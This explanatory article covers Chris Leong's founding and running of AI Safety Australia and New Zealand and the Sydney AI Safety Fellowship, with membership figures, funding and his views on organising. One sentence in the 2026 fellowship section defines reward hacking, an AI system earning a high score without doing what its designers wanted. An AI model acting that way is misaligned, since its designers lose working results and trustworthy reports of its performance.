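# Chris Leong's organising of AI safety groups and fellowships in Australia and New Zealand

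## What is AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, and what was Leong's part in it?

AI Safety Australia and New Zealand (AI Safety ANZ) is a community group for people who want to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including human loss of control over it. Chris Leong and Yanni Kyriacos founded it in 2021 or 2022 and ran it part-time until April 2024. Leong then stepped back, and Kyriacos began running it full-time. The group has offered dinners, talks, courses, retreats, careers advice and a newsletter. People in the field call this movement building or field-building, which means bringing people into a field and helping them contribute, as distinct from doing its research. Leong also started the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, a summer programme that first ran in 2022.

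Leong, whose user name is casebash, has written for years on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the Effective Altruism Forum. His listed posts on the Effective Altruism Forum begin in December 2015 with a piece on population ethics. For the next six years the titles are mostly about effective altruism, rationality and, in 2020, the pandemic. AI becomes the main subject only after he announced the fellowship in December 2021. ERA, which runs a summer research programme, took him on as a technical governance fellow in 2025. According to his biography in ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, he has also facilitated courses for BlueDot Impact and the Center for AI Safety, which teach newcomers about AI risk.

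Many early AI safety groups, including Leong's, drew their members from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. In 2022 he was recruiting mainly among effective altruists already interested in AI and people he knew, and he did little to promote the group to the general public. There is little record of him holding a formal role in Sydney's EA groups, but he wrote about why EA groups should hold meetups in July 2016, and in September 2020 he posted about a philosophy discussion group for effective altruists and rationalists.

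### The city groups

Leong wrote *AI Safety Australia and New Zealand*, the group's entry on a sister site of LessWrong, for people in either country "interested in preventing existential risk from AI", meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. He listed himself as the organiser and offered a call to anyone who wanted to get more involved. The entry links to local groups in Sydney and Melbourne.

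AI Safety Sydney had the same purpose and the same organiser. It kept its calendar on Facebook and seldom posted events elsewhere, which is one reason so little of its early programme is still publicly available. The EA Forum lists nine past events for the group, so the true number is probably higher. One of the nine was an online careers session with data scientists for people in effective altruism and AI safety.

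The Melbourne group launched on 10 June 2022 at an address on Swanston Street, in the city centre. In *AI Safety Melbourne*, Leong pitched it to a wider audience than the Sydney group, welcoming people of any experience level, including those who had never heard of AI safety. A later description of the group lists more activities (social dinners, presentations, discussions, hackathons and submissions to government) and 16 past events. It also gives a separate email address for the group and uses "we" where Leong had written "I", so local people had probably taken on some of the work by then.

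Kyriacos's *Year 2 Funding Proposal* (2025) also lists a Brisbane chapter, alongside Melbourne, among the launches of the part-time years, but doesn't say when it started or what it did. In Canberra, Leong organised a casual meetup with two local effective altruism groups when he was in town for EAGx, a regional effective altruism conference.

By July 2022, events were running monthly in Sydney and every few weeks online. Leong was still trying out formats to see which would bring a reliable turnout.

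He was also encouraging people to take AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course of weekly readings and facilitated small-group discussion. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks. BlueDot Impact later ran the course and renamed it.) If enough members had done the same reading, he could run more advanced events. He was also working on an intermediate course for people who had finished the first one or had already spent a long time on the subject. Kyriacos counts three or more fundamentals courses that the two organisers facilitated in these years, but gives no enrolment, attendance or completion figures. Because the groups were small, three courses could mean fifteen people or several times that.

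### What two part-time organisers did

Nearly everything known about the group's overall output before 2024 comes from that proposal. According to Kyriacos, the two founders together normally put in less than ten hours a week. Kyriacos does not say how they split the hours, though Leong was the one who appeared as organiser on the group listings. Both had other commitments. In a template letter to politicians, Kyriacos described doing movement building in addition to "my day job building startups".

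In that time they tested more than 15 event formats, from casual meetups to unconferences, where participants set the agenda on the day. They ran two grassroots advocacy campaigns with Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian policy organisation. They held a trial retreat at a farmstay and another over a weekend in a city. The Facebook group reached 294 members and the newsletter 118 subscribers.

This is a respectable list of activities for ten hours a week, but the only numbers about people are the two membership counts. Kyriacos does not report how many people attended the retreats or what the advocacy campaigns achieved.

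Kyriacos wrote the proposal to win funding for the period that followed, and the contrast between a modest part-time phase and a productive full-time one was central to the pitch. The proposal's account of the earlier phase is also inconsistent. Kyriacos dates the part-time period from 2022 to April 2024 in the summary, but from 2021 to 2023 in the track record. Kyriacos also gives Facebook membership as 294 at the end of the part-time phase and 478 at the start of the full-time one, with 118 newsletter subscribers at both points.

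Whether the two Facebook counts conflict depends on when the first phase ended. If it ended in April 2024, both counts describe the same moment and one of them is wrong. If it ended in December 2023, both could be right, but then the group gained 184 members in about four months under part-time organisers. That is about 46 a month, roughly twice its rate under full-time leadership. The figure of 294 may also be an old number that nobody updated.

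### The handover, and what explains the growth after it

In May 2024 Kyriacos went full-time on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an effective altruism fund that pays for work on catastrophic risks. The LTFF supports many individual researchers, but it also funds organisers. Its report on grants from May 2023 to March 2024, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, lists $140,000 for a coordinator of rationality meetups around the world and $12,000 for a mix of research and AI safety field-building in South Africa. Kyriacos's grant ran until May 2025. The proposal does not give its size.

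Leong, in Kyriacos's words, "moved on to other interests". The main one, going by the biography ERA published, was wise AI advisers, meaning AI systems that would help people make wiser decisions. He won a prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy and led a project on the subject at AI Safety Camp, where volunteers do research in teams. He was still doing some organising in December 2025, when he was taking applications for a third run of the Sydney fellowship.

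Kyriacos published two sets of much fuller figures for the following ten months or so, one in the 2025 proposal and a slightly earlier one in a funding request. *Bridge Funding for the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH)* requested $5,167 for two months of co-working space at the University of Sydney and gave the group's numbers from around the start of 2025.

| | End of part-time phase | Start of full-time phase, May 2024 | Around the start of 2025 | 27 March 2025 |
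|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers | 118 | 118 | 401 | 454 |
| Facebook members | 294 | 478 | 650+ | 700+ |
| LinkedIn followers | not given | 0 | 496 | 749 |
| Different people at meetups | not given | not given | 160+ in five cities | 350+ in six cities |

Besides the monthly meetups, the full-time phase produced a careers conference that drew about 55 attendees and sold out more than four weeks early, a series of online networking sessions, about 45 careers calls and the co-working space. Kyriacos also assembled a team of 12 volunteers. Kyriacos's *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)!* requested $14,901 to start a part-time technical course, which recruited 21 participants for its first round.

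Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. For the number of people at meetups to rise from 160 to 350, about 190 newcomers would have had to come in roughly three months, at a time when Kyriacos put monthly attendance across all the cities at a little over 50. Turnout may have jumped, or the figures in the two documents may have been counted differently. The earlier document also gives 160+ as the attendance for Sydney alone over twelve months. Kyriacos's figures for "connections" are estimates. The conference figure, possibly 100 or more, assumes that each person met at least three new people, but 55 people with three new acquaintances each make about 83 pairs. The subscriber and follower counts are more reliable, since a mailing-list service or social network records them automatically.

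Kyriacos concludes from this that moving from part-time to full-time leadership "showed significant impact multiplication", and that more staff would therefore achieve more still. Some of this is hard to dispute, since nobody could run monthly meetups in six cities, a conference and dozens of careers calls in a share of ten hours a week.

The proposal's figures allow a rough comparison of how much each hour achieved. Ten hours a week from January 2022 to April 2024 comes to about 1,200 hours, and a standard full-time job from May 2024 to late March 2025 comes to about 1,800. The newsletter gained 118 subscribers in the first period and 336 in the second, so it grew a little under twice as fast per hour in the full-time period. The Facebook group grew faster per hour in the part-time period, when it gained at least 294 members, compared with about 222 in the full-time period. These estimates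 leave out volunteers' time, and a group's first few hundred members may be the easiest to find. Even so, the main change seems to have been the number of hours, with no clear sign that working full-time made each hour more productive.

Other things also changed in May 2024. The new full-time director had 14 years' experience in marketing and related work, and the meetups had a budget of $3,600 over nine months for promotion and food. Volunteers booked the venues and greeted people. Ryan Kidd, who paid for the two months of office space, wrote that Kyriacos's operations and marketing ability had impressed him. Kidd disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to AI Safety ANZ, so he was friendly towards the organisation but also informed about it.

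Public interest in AI was also rising, and that would have brought people in under almost any organiser. The best local evidence is the first Australian AI Safety Forum, a two-day meeting on the science and governance of AI safety, which the University of Sydney hosted in November 2024. AI Safety ANZ did not run it. Nickels (2024), in *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024*, linked the forum to the momentum from new state-backed AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. By Kyriacos's own account, it drew 90 people and sold out within weeks. Gradient Institute (2024), a Sydney research organisation involved in the forum, credited it with helping to catalyse Australia's AI safety community. Kyriacos was making a similar claim for AI Safety ANZ in the same months.

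Rising interest cannot be the whole explanation either. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew more public attention to AI than ever before, yet a year and a half later the newsletter still had 118 subscribers. People may well have been looking for a group like this throughout 2023 without anybody having the time to reach them. If so, the full-time post turned existing interest into sign-ups, and would have produced fewer in 2021, when fewer people were interested. The sign-up figures alone cannot separate the two effects. A comparison with similar groups in other countries over the same months, with and without paid staff, would help, but Kyriacos does not offer one.

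### Funding and leadership since 2025

The proposal was for $121,070 to cover the twelve months after the LTFF grant ended, with $96,000 for the director's salary and $25,070 for marketing and operations. Kyriacos warned that if the money didn't arrive within two months, the group would have to stop full-time work and rely on volunteers. The targets for the coming year included 966 newsletter subscribers and meetups of at least ten people a month in each of seven cities.

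It is not clear that anyone funded the $121,070 request. Yanni Kyriacos posted it on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. His transactions there include the $5,167 for the office and the $14,901 for TARA, but nothing towards the $121,070. Any funding therefore probably came from elsewhere, possibly the LTFF, another foundation or private donors. Kyriacos still spoke as the group's director in *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, part of a 2025 federal election campaign that the head of Good Ancestors coordinated.

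Since then Kyriacos's main work appears to have become TARA, which began as an AI Safety ANZ project with a first cohort of 21. For the first round of 2026, Kyriacos reported about 75 accepted participants across six Asia-Pacific cities, including Manila, Tokyo and Singapore. Kyriacos now uses the title founder and director of TARA, although the Manifund profile still lists the old post at AI Safety ANZ.

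AI Safety ANZ continued after Leong left its leadership. In 2026 it held what it called New Zealand's first AI safety conference, a two-day event in Christchurch for academics, officials, business people and journalists, with a committee vetting ticket applications. AI Safety ANZ's *AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026* lists Emma Humphrey and Michael Kerrison as hosts. Kerrison was also the planned Melbourne organiser of Leong's fellowship that year, so the two projects still shared people. Hosting the conference doesn't mean that Humphrey and Kerrison run the group, and it remains unclear who directs it now or whether anyone draws a salary for it.

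Later in the year AI Safety ANZ organised an online panel to help people make submissions to a new parliamentary committee on AI by its 14 September deadline. In Sydney 26 people watched it together, according to Sydney AI Safety Space's *Sydney Watch Party*. Sydney AI Safety Space, which hosted them, is a community that offers free desks to anyone interested in AI safety. It has its own director, Hunter Jay, who mentions the role in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* (2026).

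## How was the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship run, and what came of it?

The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship gives a small group of people time over the summer to work on an AI safety project or decide what to do with their careers. Leong ran the first edition in person in early 2022 and the second online, and planned a third for January 2026. Most of the public evidence is about the first, because he wrote candidly about it in March 2022, within weeks of its end. He seems to have kept the fellowship somewhat apart from AI Safety ANZ, and Kyriacos left it out of a list of the two founders' work with the group from 2021 to 2023.

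### The first edition, early 2022

Leong invited applications from Australia and New Zealand for a seven-week fellowship at a WeWork shared office in Sydney, from 10 January to 25 February 2022. Fellows would spend four days a week there, or three if they needed to earn a living. They could work on their own technical, policy or movement-building projects, or build their skills. One day a week, everyone would come in to hear speakers, share ideas and ask for feedback. Leong also promised a weekly lunch, social events and a mentor, though he warned the mentor might be fairly junior. He could give up to two fellows from outside Sydney $1,000 each towards flights and accommodation, which he acknowledged was not much compared with the real cost.

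Unlike AGI Safety Fundamentals, the fellowship had no syllabus, and fellows had to decide for themselves how to use the seven weeks.

Leong traced the idea to four influences. While looking into how people enter AI safety, he noticed that effective altruists were setting up shared workspaces in more and more cities. Kat Woods, who had started several effective altruism organisations, had suggested a lightweight research agency. Leong turned this into an in-person programme, because he isn't keen on remote ones, and made it short enough to serve as a trial. He also liked the WeWork where JJ Hepburn, later his main adviser, had hosted an AI safety meetup. Finally, he heard that WeWork was discounting memberships, which meant he might be able to pay for the programme himself.

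Leong was also influenced by a warning from Michael Aird, a researcher in effective altruism, that mentorship was crucial to any programme for developing researchers. Leong did not know whom he could get as mentors, so he mostly advertised non-research projects. Anyone proposing independent research had to have already shown they could do it, for instance with a PhD or a first-class honours degree. He eventually found good mentors, and later thought he could have taken more junior people.

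Leong listed nine kinds of project on the application form. They included planning a retreat or conference, volunteering for an AI safety organisation, studying machine learning (for people with a long enough record in the field) and improving LessWrong's wiki entries on AI safety. His favourite was for two people to think hard about how to improve AI safety work in Australia and New Zealand, and ideally then organise something themselves.

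Leong accepted everyone who applied, and the first cohort had five fellows. Only one had a research project. Two had just finished their honours years and were on track to begin PhDs, and two wanted to change careers. Those four spent the time deciding whether to move towards AI safety, what to focus on if they did, and what to do next. None of that was on the list of nine, but Leong thought it would be silly to distract a future PhD student with a side project when the doctorate mattered so much more.

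The fellowship opened around the peak of Australia's Omicron wave. When Leong began planning it, nearly everyone who wanted two vaccine doses had received them, and it was far from clear that the new variant would cause trouble. He then spent the first few weeks in isolation, which left his co-organiser, James Dao, with far more work than Dao had expected. New Zealanders would have had to quarantine when they went home, and the only one who applied was going on to the United States anyway.

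Leong also set aside up to two places for "working fellows", AI programmers or similar experts who would do their ordinary jobs at the WeWork and share what they knew. He offered to pay half of their membership, then all of it, but got no applications either time. People who already had somewhere to work seem to have had little use for a free desk. A friend eventually agreed to do it as a favour. He stayed home to avoid Omicron, but he gave a short talk and organised one group discussion.

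Leong thinks that organisers often put on talks because people expect a fellowship to have them. With so few fellows, he could have speakers open with a brief talk, so that everyone knew what they could usefully ask about, and build the rest of the session around questions. The catering went less well, as he had under-budgeted for vegan food and something went wrong with nearly every group order. Once, he received a single kebab from a different restaurant instead of the five vegan poke bowls he had ordered.

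### What Leong would do differently

Apart from the virus, most of the trouble came from starting late. The fellowship had to fit the university summer break, so once Leong had the idea he could either hurry or wait a year. He asked for applications by 9 December and accepted them until the 16th, less than four weeks before the start. By then many suitable students probably had other plans. The rest could not know how much money they would get, because Leong was still waiting to hear from the LTFF. He had been reluctant to chase it until the last minute, which he considered a mistake.

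The rush also meant that he would ask his advisers a question, wait perhaps six hours and then go ahead without an answer. He was still uneasy afterwards about how much he had decided alone. He hoped to avoid these problems the following year by starting much earlier.

The 2026 timetable was almost as tight. The main deadline was 7 December for a start on 10 January, only two days more than the first fellows had. Leong may well have begun planning sooner, though, and he told applicants from the outset that there would be no stipend.

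Leong nearly ran the first edition without a co-organiser. Dao had considered applying with a project on using AI for biosecurity, which was outside the programme's scope, and Leong asked him to help run the programme instead. Leong had at first worried that a second organiser would add more coordination work than help in such a small programme, but his weeks in isolation changed his mind. Hepburn had expected to be overseas, so without Dao there might have been nobody to step in. Leong also reasoned that most of a pilot's value lies in the later programmes it can lead to, and that these are more likely if two people have run the first one. Dao did not help organise the 2026 edition, but Leong had a partner in Sydney by the time he advertised it.

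Accepting every applicant made Leong anxious, because turning some away would have looked better to funders. He was happy with the fellows, though, and attributed their quality to self-selection. He thought only people already serious about AI safety were likely to apply at short notice for a seven-week fellowship with uncertain funding and mentors.

Leong had less luck finding people to plan the growth of AI safety work in the region, the project he cared about most. Some applicants proposed to do this, but most of them had written it down because he had ranked it first, and they had no particular enthusiasm for it or relevant experience. Aird had told him that suitable people would be harder to find than he thought, and Leong came to agree.

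Four of the five fellows were reflecting on their futures, which also made it hard to see how they were getting on. Leong planned to ask anyone doing the same in future to write a short document, with key questions at the start, an update halfway through and a final version at the end, so that he and the other fellows could see where that person needed help. He sent out the feedback survey a few weeks after the programme had ended, and few people replied. The delay lost him his best chance of a systematic record of what the fellows had got out of the programme, and he resolved to have the survey ready before the next group left.

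Leong at first asked a lot of participants, to set a high standard from the first year. He relaxed this when he realised that he would otherwise have too few regular participants for the programme to sustain itself. For the next edition he planned to emphasise flexibility, and he would ask for more in later years only if good applicants far outnumbered the places.

### Who paid for it

It is unclear whether the LTFF paid for any of the first edition. Leong learned its decision very late, and did not say in March 2022 what the decision was. He thanked Hunter Jay (now director of Sydney AI Safety Space), Greg Colbourn and Eugene Lubarsky for backstop funding, which normally means money promised in case nobody else pays. He did not give a total cost or say whether he had needed their money.

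In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported on the LTFF's grants for the second half of 2021 without naming Leong or the fellowship. The fund could still have supported the fellowship in that period, because they left out two grants at the applicants' request and described several others anonymously, although none of those descriptions resembles a summer programme in Sydney. The fund could also have paid in a later round.

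In the same round the fund gave $305,000 to the PIBBSS Fellowship, a new summer programme that connected people from other disciplines with AI safety mentors. Evan Hubinger, who assessed that application, wrote that the strong selection of mentors was the main reason for the grant. He worried most that participants with little background in AI safety might not stay in the field. Leong's fellows were already serious about AI safety, but while planning the programme he didn't know who would mentor them, which probably made his application harder to judge, whatever the fund decided. Small regional projects could win money, since Bergal and colleagues also list $4,562 to Effective Altruism Sweden for a Nordic conference on existential risk.

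### The second edition, online

Leong does not appear to have published the dates of the second fellowship or how many people took part. In March 2022 he was talking about running it again the next year, so the summer of 2022–23 is a reasonable guess, but it could have been later.

On the programme's 2026 website, Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, the organisers call the second edition "subjectively much less effective" than the first and blame the online format. That fits Leong's earlier dislike of remote programmes. He also thought the more experienced fellows had done much to bring the newer ones into the community in 2022, which is probably harder to do on video calls. The organisers still report strong positive feedback on the choice of speakers, and several participants now work in AI safety.

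### The 2026 edition as planned

For the third edition, Leong went back to meeting in person, with a lighter timetable. It was planned to run for ten weeks, seven of them partly in person, from 10 January to 1 March 2026, and three remote, when the organisers would help fellows finish their projects and plan their next steps. Before the start, fellows would meet on a call and refine their project ideas. After an opening weekend unconference, they had to come in only on Saturdays, from 10am to 6pm, with an optional second day during the week.

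The organisers expected 5 to 10 hours of project work a week and about eight hours for everything else, including lunch and half an hour of mentoring. The total of 13 to 18 hours was about half of what four full days a week would have required in 2022, so a student or someone with a job could probably manage it.

The weekly two-hour discussion had no standard curriculum. Leong and his colleagues intended to choose topics to suit the cohort, and to spend a good deal of time on how to reason about a technology as uncertain as AGI. They advised people not to apply if they thought predictions about AGI were pointless or only wanted to write code.

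They also expected applicants to know the basics of machine learning, even for governance work, and the core ideas of AI safety, such as reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Applicants did not need to have taken a course, though, and the organisers said that one of the top fellows of 2022 had never completed an AI safety programme.

The range of subjects looks wider than in 2022, when Leong ruled out Dao's biosecurity project. The organisers listed AI-enabled pandemics, conflict between great powers and large-scale cyberattacks alongside loss of control, and said they might consider exceptional candidates interested in the welfare of AI systems or the economics of advanced AI.

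The fellowship offered no stipends or accommodation. Fellows would get free lunches, desks two days a week and computing power for experiments, and the strongest candidates might have their flights reimbursed, up to the cost of travel within the region.

The organisers also told applicants that career progress was only a secondary aim. They promised to do their best to equip fellows to make a difference, and suggested that people who wanted a prestigious programme look elsewhere. It is hard to tell how much this would have changed a fellow's experience, since they still offered mentoring, networking and help with job applications. The clearest practical difference is probably in whom they hoped to attract, since they thought the programme would best suit people open to changing direction.

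Leong was to run the Sydney cohort with Jack Payne, a machine-learning engineer who had been involved in AI Safety ANZ for about 18 months and had completed Kyriacos's TARA course. The community that grew up in the full-time years was therefore supplying organisers as well as potential fellows. Michael Kerrison, a consultant and former data scientist, would run a second cohort in Melbourne if enough good candidates applied. The organisers do not appear to have published a review of the programme, or to have said whether the Melbourne cohort went ahead or how many people took part in either city.

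### What became of the fellows

Three of the five people in the first edition were working in AI safety by late 2025. A fourth had co-founded an organisation working on existential risk, which still exists, though he has moved on. The organisers gave these figures on the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship website while recruiting for 2026. They added that this was "certainly not counterfactual impact", which is the difference the programme made to what the fellows would otherwise have done.

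They were right to add that, because with only five people, one different career choice would have moved the share working in AI safety from 60% to 40% or 80%. Even if the five had been a random sample of the people such a programme might attract, a standard 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 15% to 95%.

By Leong's account, the fellows were unusually committed, and two were already looking to change careers before the programme began. Some would probably have entered the field without him, especially as it grew over the next few years.

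The fellows also have no comparison group, because Leong turned nobody down. If he had had more applicants than places, he could have tracked the people who narrowly missed out and seen how many ended up in the field anyway. The organisers warned that AI safety has become much more competitive, so even a true success rate from 2022 would be a poor guide for later fellows.

In March 2022, Leong expected most of the fellowship's impact to come from two people who had been interested in AI safety but had not really acted on it. They had since spoken to 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, and Effective Thesis, which helps students choose research topics. They had also attended a Stanford conference on existential risk, and both were applying for money from effective altruism funders. He thought the fellowship might also have nudged two others who were already considering a change of career.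 By elimination, the first two were probably the honours graduates.

The later figures give this estimate some support. Four of the five went on to work in AI safety or to co-found an existential risk organisation, so at least one of the two newcomers did. The organisers don't say whether it was one or both, and it isn't clear what either would have done without the fellowship. Asking those two would tell us more about its effect than the job titles of all five. Several people from the online edition also work in AI safety, but the organisers still consider that edition much less effective, so they evidently don't judge the programme by job titles alone.

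Leong expected later editions to attract more applicants as the fellowship became better established, but he saw that his other local organising might reduce its counterfactual impact by reaching the same people first. If a 2026 fellow later takes a job in AI safety, it will be harder to credit the fellowship than it was in 2022, when AI Safety ANZ was a small part-time effort and people in Sydney had fewer ways to get into the field.

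## What did Leong think local organising was for?

In July 2022, Leong thought the main purpose of a local group was to help people who already cared about AI safety become able to contribute to it. Once a group was big enough to keep going, he didn't think its size was the most important thing to work on. He explained this in a quick write-up of his projects and the assumptions behind them. He thought more organisers should write such accounts, even unpolished ones.

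Leong hoped that most of his projects would make the field bigger. He saw that this is worthwhile only if a wide range of people can contribute to AI safety, or if only a few special people can make a real difference but broad recruitment finds enough of them to justify the effort. He didn't commit to either view in writing, though in one-on-one conversations he told people that more of them could make a difference than they tended to think.

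If only a few people make a real difference, a small group could easily include none of them. For example, if one recruit in a hundred could make such a difference, a group of 50 would have about a 60% chance of including none. Recruiting mainly among people who were already interested, as Leong did, should improve the odds.

### Depth before size

Leong thought it mattered more to help committed people turn AI safety into a career than to get more people interested, so he wanted members to have AGI Safety Fundamentals as a shared baseline. Prioritising committed people was fairly common within effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* describes a funnel, with broad audiences at the top and fewer, highly engaged people lower down, and recommends concentrating on the lower part.

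He was also trying to work out what kind of community could solve the alignment problem (roughly, how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend). His tentative answer was that its members would need to be highly intelligent, dedicated and open-minded, and to understand which parts of the problem mattered most. He believed most alignment work had only marginal impact, but wasn't confident about which parts mattered most.

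Leong planned to try out events until turnout was reliable, then work out how to help the regulars become able to contribute, and eventually hand the group to someone who might be better suited to running it. He also hoped that success would lead to more national organisers dedicated to AI safety. Canada already had one. In May 2022 the LTFF awarded Wyatt Tessari $87,000 to connect and expand the AGI safety community there, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

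Getting people to turn up before knowing quite what to do with them resembles something Leong had warned against six years earlier. In *Reasons for EA Meetups to Exist* (2016), he borrowed an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, whose college had an atheist club because the Christians and Buddhists had clubs. Its members then had to think of atheist activities. Leong feared that effective altruism societies would, for the same reason, put on talks nobody wanted, so he listed six possible purposes for a meetup: direct good works, advocacy, recruitment, training in effective altruism, general skills and company.

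Leong thought recruitment mattered most for a new group's survival, but saw that newcomers would rarely share the founders' enthusiasm for recruiting and would need another reason to come. In 2022 he knew what he wanted members to become, which the atheist club had not, but he lacked a programme to get them there.

Leong acknowledged that the events gave people far less time than they needed to learn the field. A three-hour event every month, for instance, adds up to 36 hours a year, or about one working week. He therefore expected much of the benefit to come from keeping people engaged and exposing them to important ideas. Retreats would give him longer with people, but he thought the same problem would remain. The fellowship, however, gave participants weeks to think or build skills, and he suspected it might be one of the most valuable things he ran.

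Leong suspected that his online posts reached few people and that most readers soon forgot them, so he wanted communities whose members had absorbed the same ideas. Building that shared knowledge takes a lot of members' time, requires somebody to decide which ideas everyone should know, and can lead to conformity. The risk of conformity is awkward for Leong because he wanted open-minded members and was himself unsure which research mattered.

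He also worried about the handover. A successor would need good judgement, which is hard to define, and would one day have to choose another competent successor. He was reluctant to hand over before he had found activities that worked. Having Kyriacos as a co-founder must have made the choice easier.

Leong saw some value in a group apart from its events. Its existence prompts people to think about starting projects, and a named organiser gives them somebody to ask. Leong thought this also reduced self-doubt. These benefits would hardly show up in attendance figures, so they are difficult to confirm or rule out.

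### Whether there was enough time

If advanced AI arrives soon, a slow method of producing researchers may finish too late. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, imagined a new local group that took two years to develop good programmes and two more to grow, then ran for five. Its members would need five years to become capable researchers, then do five years of useful work. The whole process would take 19 years, so the last benefits of a group founded in 2022 would come in about 2041. He urged people who might be good organisers to start sooner, and hoped that some general effective altruism organisers would find successors and move to AI safety.

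The 19 years are how long a group needs to have its full effect. On the same assumptions, someone who joined in the first year could start useful research in about the sixth. A commenter called Justis also doubted that training took so long, and had the impression that many leading safety researchers had produced good work almost at once or after a year or so. If that is typical of the people a local group attracts, the case for starting one late is much stronger than Leong's example suggests.

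Other commenters thought the urgent period for this work might already be over. Thomas Woodside argued that if AGI were five years away, recruiting undergraduates would not matter, although talking to executives, policymakers and established researchers would follow a different timetable. Leong added a note accepting that the urgent period might have passed. He said he had written mainly for people who expected AGI to take longer, to remind them how slowly recruitment produces results.

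Abby Hoskin asked why anyone worried about short timelines would not move people out of community building and into alignment research. Leong said he would be more sympathetic to this view if he were more confident that timelines were short, but he put the chance between 25% and 70%. He added that humanity's best chances of survival might be in scenarios where AI takes longer, which would make it reasonable to plan for those. This is a fair reason to do some work that pays off slowly, but it doesn't show how much of that work to do.

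Hoskin also pointed out that several funders were already eager to support AI safety. Leong had suggested creating more specialised funding programmes because he thought a separate name would attract more applicants, even if the same people assessed them. He became less sure of this during the exchange, because organisers are more likely than most to know what funding is available.

### Flexible help and standard rules

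In *Community Building*, Leong (2022) distinguished micro and macro approaches to running a programme. In the micro approach, organisers get to know individuals and adapt the programme to them. In the macro approach, they set standard rules and limit exceptions, which keeps the programme consistent and manageable.

If a participant has a lecture that clashes with part of the day, an organiser taking the micro approach might move lunch an hour earlier to fit around the lecture. An organiser taking the macro approach would politely refuse to reschedule a session, even if everybody could make the new time, because finding that time would use up other people's attention.

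Flexibility suits small groups, or programmes with few participants per organiser. Large programmes need rules even if they have plenty of staff, because individual judgements soon produce glaring inconsistencies. Rules can also make a programme look more official and encourage commitment. Too much personal attention can make people uncomfortable, since they may not want to inconvenience anyone.

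Leong expected organisers to begin with the micro approach and adopt more rules as their communities grew. A new group needs every participant it can get, and can do favours that would be impossible with a hundred members. He thought the first Sydney fellowship, which had five fellows, needed at least four. With fewer, they would have had little chance to learn from each other, and he feared that a visible failure would put people off applying or helping the next year.

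The fellowship itself had moved the other way, relaxing its rules to attract more participants. In 2026 the programme was still very small, and its organisers offered to work around university timetables.

### The online projects

Leong applied the same thinking to people he would never meet at a local event. He produced a competition for those who were interested in AI safety but kept putting things off, which Marc Carauleanu ran in October 2022. Entrants chose a goal, such as finishing a book or organising a dinner, and had until the end of the month to complete it. *Announcing the AI Safety Nudge Competition to Help Beat Procrastination* (2022) offered finishers a place in a draw for ten prizes of $100, plus two more for people in Australia and New Zealand. The organisers relied on an honour system and excluded approaches to politicians, journalists and top AI researchers, because they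 thought people should consider these carefully and not rush them to meet a deadline.

Leong had earlier suggested a similar contest for small actions. When a commenter asked how anyone would know whether the actions made a difference, he replied that the point was to instil agency, so that people would start looking for more things to do.

The LTFF awarded Leong $5,200 for the competition. Bergal and colleagues also list $50,000 from the fund for Marius Hobbhahn to pilot a programme based on the same idea, which would nudge promising people into the field faster.

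Leong's competition attracted 76 applicants, of whom 31 reported finishing their goal. Each finished goal cost about $170 of grant money, and a goal could be as small as reading one article. Applicants had rated their chance of finishing at 7.7 out of 10 with the competition and 4.2 without it, and the organisers took the gap as a sign that the competition would help. Those who finished gave similar ratings afterwards, 7.0 and 4.5.

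The actual completion rate was 41%, though, almost exactly what the applicants had predicted for themselves without a competition. They may have been too optimistic in both predictions, in which case the prizes could still have helped. To find out, the organisers would have had to give some applicants the deadline and reminders but no prize, and compare them with the rest. The competition was meant to stop applicants from procrastinating, but procrastination was the reason non-finishers gave most often.

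The organisers had also launched before their publicity was ready, and concluded that such a competition would work better alongside a conference or a major book launch. Leong made a related argument that October in *Idea*, a post about what to offer people after an EAGx conference. He noticed that he was most motivated just after these events, and suggested offering courses, retreats and advice calls while others felt the same way. People would have about two weeks to sign up for anything long, and a course might start four to six weeks after the conference.

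Leong was running a local AGI Safety Fundamentals course himself, but he had been persuaded to do it only after EAGx Australia, and the excitement had faded by the time the course was ready. An organiser of EAGxBerkeley replied that they already had a similar plan, and that the main difficulty was finding people who could run retreats and other serious follow-up events.

Leong listed an AI Safety Prioritisation course among his projects in July 2022. It was probably the intermediate course he was preparing at the time. A course on priorities would have fit his belief that members needed to know which parts of the problem mattered most. He does not appear to have published a syllabus, enrolment figures or results for it.

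The last of these projects was a small grant round. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending a major source of money for effective altruism. In *AI Safety Microgrant Round*, Leong, Morenikeji and Kristoffersson (2022) offered $6,000 of their own money in grants of up to $2,000, partly to show that individuals could fund projects. They preferred field-building because technical proposals would be harder to assess. They also wanted each grant to make a difference, so they were unenthusiastic about adding an eleventh fellow to a programme that already had ten.

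Leong had seen what such sums could fund. An Australian organisation had recently given him money to hire two course facilitators at $1,000 each, and the original plan for the Sydney fellowship was for three people to contribute $2,000 each.

The round was probably more useful for its simplicity than its speed. The form took less than 15 minutes to fill in, but someone who applied on the first day might have waited a month for a follow-up call. The LTFF's median response time in that period was 29 days. The three funders do not appear to have announced who received the money. In June 2023, Leong told a reader who asked about the round that it had been a one-off, and that he saw no need for another now that two other organisations, Nonlinear and Lightcone, had run grant rounds.

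### Who can contribute

The collapse of FTX also affected how Leong thought organisers should talk to their members. In *Models of movement building*, Leong (2023) recommended that newcomers to effective altruism learn why organisers do what they do, because people lose motivation when decisions look arbitrary. He had found much of the criticism after the collapse hard to evaluate because the critics did not engage with the reasoning behind movement building. His own account from July 2022 was an early example of this openness.

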